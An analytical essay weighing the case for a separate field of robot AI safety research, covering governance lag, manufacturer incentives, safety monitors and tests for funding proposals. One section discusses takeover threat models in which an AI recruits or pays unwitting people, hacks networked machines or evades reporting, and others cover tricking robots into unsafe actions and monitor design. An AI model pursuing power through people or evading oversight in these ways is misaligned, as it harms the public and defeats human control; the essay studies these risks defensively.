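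Coefficient Giving, a larger funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has asked for different work. Its *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* invites applications to study how fast robots are improving and what that means for economic growth, military power and AI takeover. The funder notes that the largest models for manipulation train on about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. Data appears to be the main constraint, which could ease quickly as companies put more robots to work. Other funders could use the findings to judge how urgent the technical research is.

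### Is slow government the bigger danger?

Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, thinks the biggest risk is governance lag. He defines it as the delay and mismatch between a measurable change in how companies use robots and a response from public institutions that can deal with the effects. The lag ends with a new legal duty, a formal review or money that reaches the affected workers, but not with press statements or preliminary consultations.

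He divides the lag into the time it takes to see a change, act on it, and help the people who lose out. Suppose robots take over part of the work in a country's warehouses. If the statistics office notices after 12 months, the labour ministry funds retraining 18 months later, and the first workers receive help after another 6 months, the total lag is three years. Coverage matters as well as speed, because a ministry that responds within a month, but only to the tenth of warehouses that report to it, still misses the rest.

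Liu calls governance lag a risk multiplier because it determines whether governments catch other problems early. This is a good argument for better reporting, but it doesn't show that the lag is the biggest risk, because he doesn't compare its size with that of any other. Even a fast regulator can't set a limit on dangerous decisions by household robots until testers can measure them, so his argument supports technical research as much as it competes with it.

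### Robots could inherit their safety from general models

The simplest objection to a separate field is that robots get their intelligence from general AI models, so making those models safe will make robots safe. The large general models in EmbodiSafety accepted far fewer harmful requests than the small ones adapted for robots, which is some evidence for this view. A manufacturer could therefore improve its robot's refusals just by using a better general model as the planner. *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, doesn't discuss robots in particular but takes a compatible view of AI as a whole, arguing that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

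A stronger version of the objection is that general AI will soon do robotics research itself, including the safety research. Häon and Stocking reply that skilled robots may arrive before AI can do that. Nobody can check this forecast yet. A better reply is that even if an AI could devise a new safety method in an hour, showing that it works would still take thousands of hours of trials on a physical robot.

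The favourite counterexample of the Physical AI Safety Institute's founders is a robot that photographed a confidential document for a user. The institute treats this as evidence that Claude's safety training is shallow, but Claude may simply have failed to read the screen. In *Beyond alignment* (Science Robotics, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue more generally that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, so robots need several layers of context-aware protection. Ravichandran adds in the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that even reasonable instructions can lead to harm.

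The objection that general AI safety research will also make robots safe is largely right about planners, which are general models and improve as those models do. It is wrong about the vision-language-action model (VLA), which learns mainly to carry out instructions. A funder who accepts this would leave work on verbal refusals to the general AI companies and pay for research on how robots turn plans into motor commands.

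### AI can already act through people

Another objection is that an AI system doesn't need a body to do physical harm. Coefficient Giving reports that several people came to believe an AI system was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. Häon and Stocking concede that leading AI systems could currently get people to act more easily than they could control a robot. An AI system could also pay people who don't know whom they are working for, or break into machines already connected to a network. On this view, research on persuasion and hacking protects against more harm than safety research on robots.

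The reply is that people are unreliable accomplices. Coefficient Giving points out that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree, and anyone who is asked can go to the police. Suppose an AI system needs five helpers and hears 20 refusals while it looks for them. If each person who refuses has a one in ten chance of reporting the request, the chance that nobody does is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

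so the plot would come to light about seven times in eight. Robots don't report requests unless somebody builds them to. Coefficient Giving also cites an argument by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, that an AI system can't keep power for long while it depends on people to maintain its hardware.

The objection is strong today for a funder who cares only about AI takeover, though it will weaken as robots become more skilled. It barely applies to accidents. A robot that puts a hot pan beside a toddler does harm because it has a body, and research on persuasion won't prevent that.

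### Manufacturers have to make robots safe to sell them

Companies that sell robots have a strong reason to pay for safety research themselves, because customers don't want a home robot that drops knives. These companies also have the hardware and data to do the research well, and they can correct a whole fleet with one validated update, as Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* observes of self-driving cars. The Physical AI Safety Institute accepts much of this. It expects companies to fix ordinary failures without help, and wants to work on robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm.

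Buyers can see frequent failures but not rare ones. If a robot model seriously injures someone once in every 10,000 years of use, a magazine that tests 20 units for a year has a 0.2% chance of seeing an injury, and nearly every owner will write a good review. A fleet of 100,000 would still injure about ten people a year, including some neighbours and visitors who didn't choose the robot.

Alt and colleagues also appeal to history, citing British factories of the 1830s, where many workers lost fingers and hands to machines before regulation addressed the danger. In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle near Phoenix in 2018. Its automatic braking system was disengaged, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*. Uber wasn't selling that car, so the case is better evidence about companies rushing to develop products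 than about the products they sell. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that without enough regulation and clear standards, makers of self-driving vehicles will cut corners to reach the market.

Funders can leave failures that buyers easily notice, such as dropped cups, to the manufacturers. Their money does more good on safety problems that buyers can't judge for themselves, for example by funding independent tests for rare injuries.

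### Robot engineers already have the tools

Engineers have kept people safe around machines for decades without knowing how the machines decided what to do. A weak motor can't crush a hand, whatever model controls it. An emergency stop on its own circuit works even if the model misjudges the situation. This approach also has a long record of tested parts and injury data, which alignment research lacks. A funder could reasonably conclude that the money should go to robotics departments and that a new field would only rename old problems.

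Alt and colleagues reply that existing standards deal with the force of collisions, while a useful robot has to touch things all the time. They say most work involving contact therefore currently needs a fence or similar equipment. They grant that self-driving cars have well-established safety methods, but a car's main task is to avoid contact, unlike a household robot's. Alt and colleagues overstate the need for fences, since ISO/TS 15066 already allows a robot to touch people within limits on force and pressure.

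The third group makes the opposite mistake of calling collision prevention a solved problem that has nothing to do with the model, and says that researchers should turn to the model's decisions. Published filters for VLAs still allow collisions, even in simulation, so robot engineers have plenty left to do on action safety, and they are the right people to do it. But none of their tools would stop a robot from gently rolling away someone's wheelchair. This part of the problem needs people who understand models, and a grant that required both kinds of expertise would suit it better than one to robot engineers or model researchers alone.

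### Safety research might speed up the robots

Some people worry that robot safety research makes robots more capable, and so brings forward the dangers it is meant to prevent. The experiments give this worry some support, since SafeVLA and several safety filters also helped robots complete more tasks. Safer robots also sell better, and each robot sold can collect data for training the next model.

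Alt and colleagues answer that a careful research agenda and selective publication can advance safety faster than capability. They offer no evidence for this, and selective publication would also hold back other safety researchers. They also point to IS-Bench, where safety prompts reduced the number of tasks completed, so the effect on capability depends on the method.

A better answer to the objection is that a few million dollars for safety will hardly change the speed of an industry that has raised $18.7 billion, but could multiply the number of independent tests. The objection still gives funders a reason to prefer tests and monitors to new training methods, though developers can learn from a published test too. The objection matters most for armed robots, since an army could use a better collision filter to move them through a crowded building.

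### Three tests of concrete content

A funder who accepts the case for a separate field of robot safety research still has to choose between proposals, and some only restate a general worry about AI. To help identify these, they should expect a technical proposal to state a measurable property and include an experiment that could show the idea to be wrong. A policy proposal should also state a measurable property, set a threshold, and say who enforces it.

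The table applies them to one proposal from each of the four groups of authors.

| Proposal | Measurable property | Experiment that could fail | Threshold and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that flags unfamiliar situations | Yes | Yes | Not a policy |
| Overseer that doesn't share the model's blind spots | Yes, after someone defines it | Yes | None proposed |
| Warehouse triggers for government action | Yes | A pilot, with no stated result that would count as failure | Threshold but no enforcer |
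| Preserving human agency in places redesigned for robots | No | No | No |

In one of the Physical AI Safety Institute's example competitions, entrants receive recordings of a robot at work and build a monitor that flags the ones unlike what the robot was trained on. The score combines how quickly the monitor reacts with its AUROC, a standard statistic that gives the probability that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar episode as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which provides a clear baseline for failure.

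A monitor with a good score might still not be useful in a product. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of those but also 5% of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 episodes it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 50 is real. An owner whose robot did 50 tasks a day would get two or three false alarms daily. The organisers could keep such a monitor from scoring well by also counting false alarms, at a realistic rate of unfamiliar episodes.

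The third group asks whether an overseer, such as a safety filter, can be independent of the model it watches. They don't say how to measure this, but a tester could divide the filter's miss rate on the model's own mistakes by its miss rate on dangerous commands that testers stage. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence. If the filter missed 1 in 10 of the model's own mistakes and 1 in 1,000 staged commands, the ratio would be 100. The experiment is possible, but to show that the filter misses fewer than 1% of the model's own mistakes, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. A model that makes one mistake every 1,000 hours would have to run for 300,000 hours to make that many, so testers would have to produce most of them in simulation or in deliberately difficult rooms.

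For a warehouse company, Liu suggests that a government review could begin when robots' working hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. It could also begin when one platform controls more than half the automated capacity in a region. He calls these numbers illustrative and does not name a specific agency to collect the data or act on it. The limits on hours would also miss slow change. If robot hours grew by 15% a year and workers' hours fell by 8%, the changes in hours would not trigger a review, but after five years robots would be working twice as many hours and people a third fewer. A second trigger based on the total change over five years would catch this, and a labour ministry could enforce both triggers if a law required companies to report the data.

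Alt and colleagues' proposal is the one that fails. They warn that once robots do most of the work in an industry, companies will redesign its buildings around machines, and people will forget how to do the work. They compare this to cities built for cars, which planners now struggle to change back. The worry is plausible, and there are already signs of it in ports and warehouses. But they respond to it by saying that designing technology to maintain human agency is an open and important problem. They don't say what they would measure, what result would prove them wrong, or what anyone should be required to do.

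A port could test this worry by switching its robots off for a day each year and counting the containers its staff can still move. If the number stayed the same for ten years, the worry would have been wrong for that port. If it fell below a level set by its regulator, the port would have to train more people or keep more equipment that they can operate by hand.

### What would change the researchers' minds

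The third group lists five findings that would weaken its case. The last column of the table compares each finding with the evidence available at the end of 2026.

| Finding | What it would mean | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trained into a model holds up in real use, in unusual conditions and under attack | Robots need no separate overseer | Recoloured walls, floors and doors were enough to make SafeVLA less safe |
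| Safety results from a simulator reliably predict results on hardware | Robot testing is an ordinary benchmarking problem | *LEASH* found a check that did clearly worse on hardware |
| Standards bodies find a sound way to certify trained controllers | What remains is engineering | No accepted method yet |
| Existing tools for groups of AI agents also work for robots that affect each other through shared spaces | No separate research on groups of robots | Very little either way |
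| Models work out purpose and consent from what they perceive | More data would solve the problem | They can't when two scenes look and sound the same |

The second finding is the easiest to look for, since a laboratory only has to repeat some of its simulated scenes on hardware. The fifth is a poor test as it stands, because no model could pass it when a cook and an attacker behave identically, so the result would always support the researchers. A fairer test would measure how often the scene contains enough information to tell them apart.

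Many cognitive scientists think that some abilities, such as intuitive physics, are easier to learn with a body. If models turned out to acquire those abilities from text alone, Alt and colleagues would no longer think that robot models need their own safety methods, though they would still want better ways to specify safe behaviour and monitor robots. They seem to concede too much to their opponents. A model that had learned physics entirely from text would still have to send commands to motors, and someone would have to check whether training it to refuse requests in words also stopped the arm from carrying them out.
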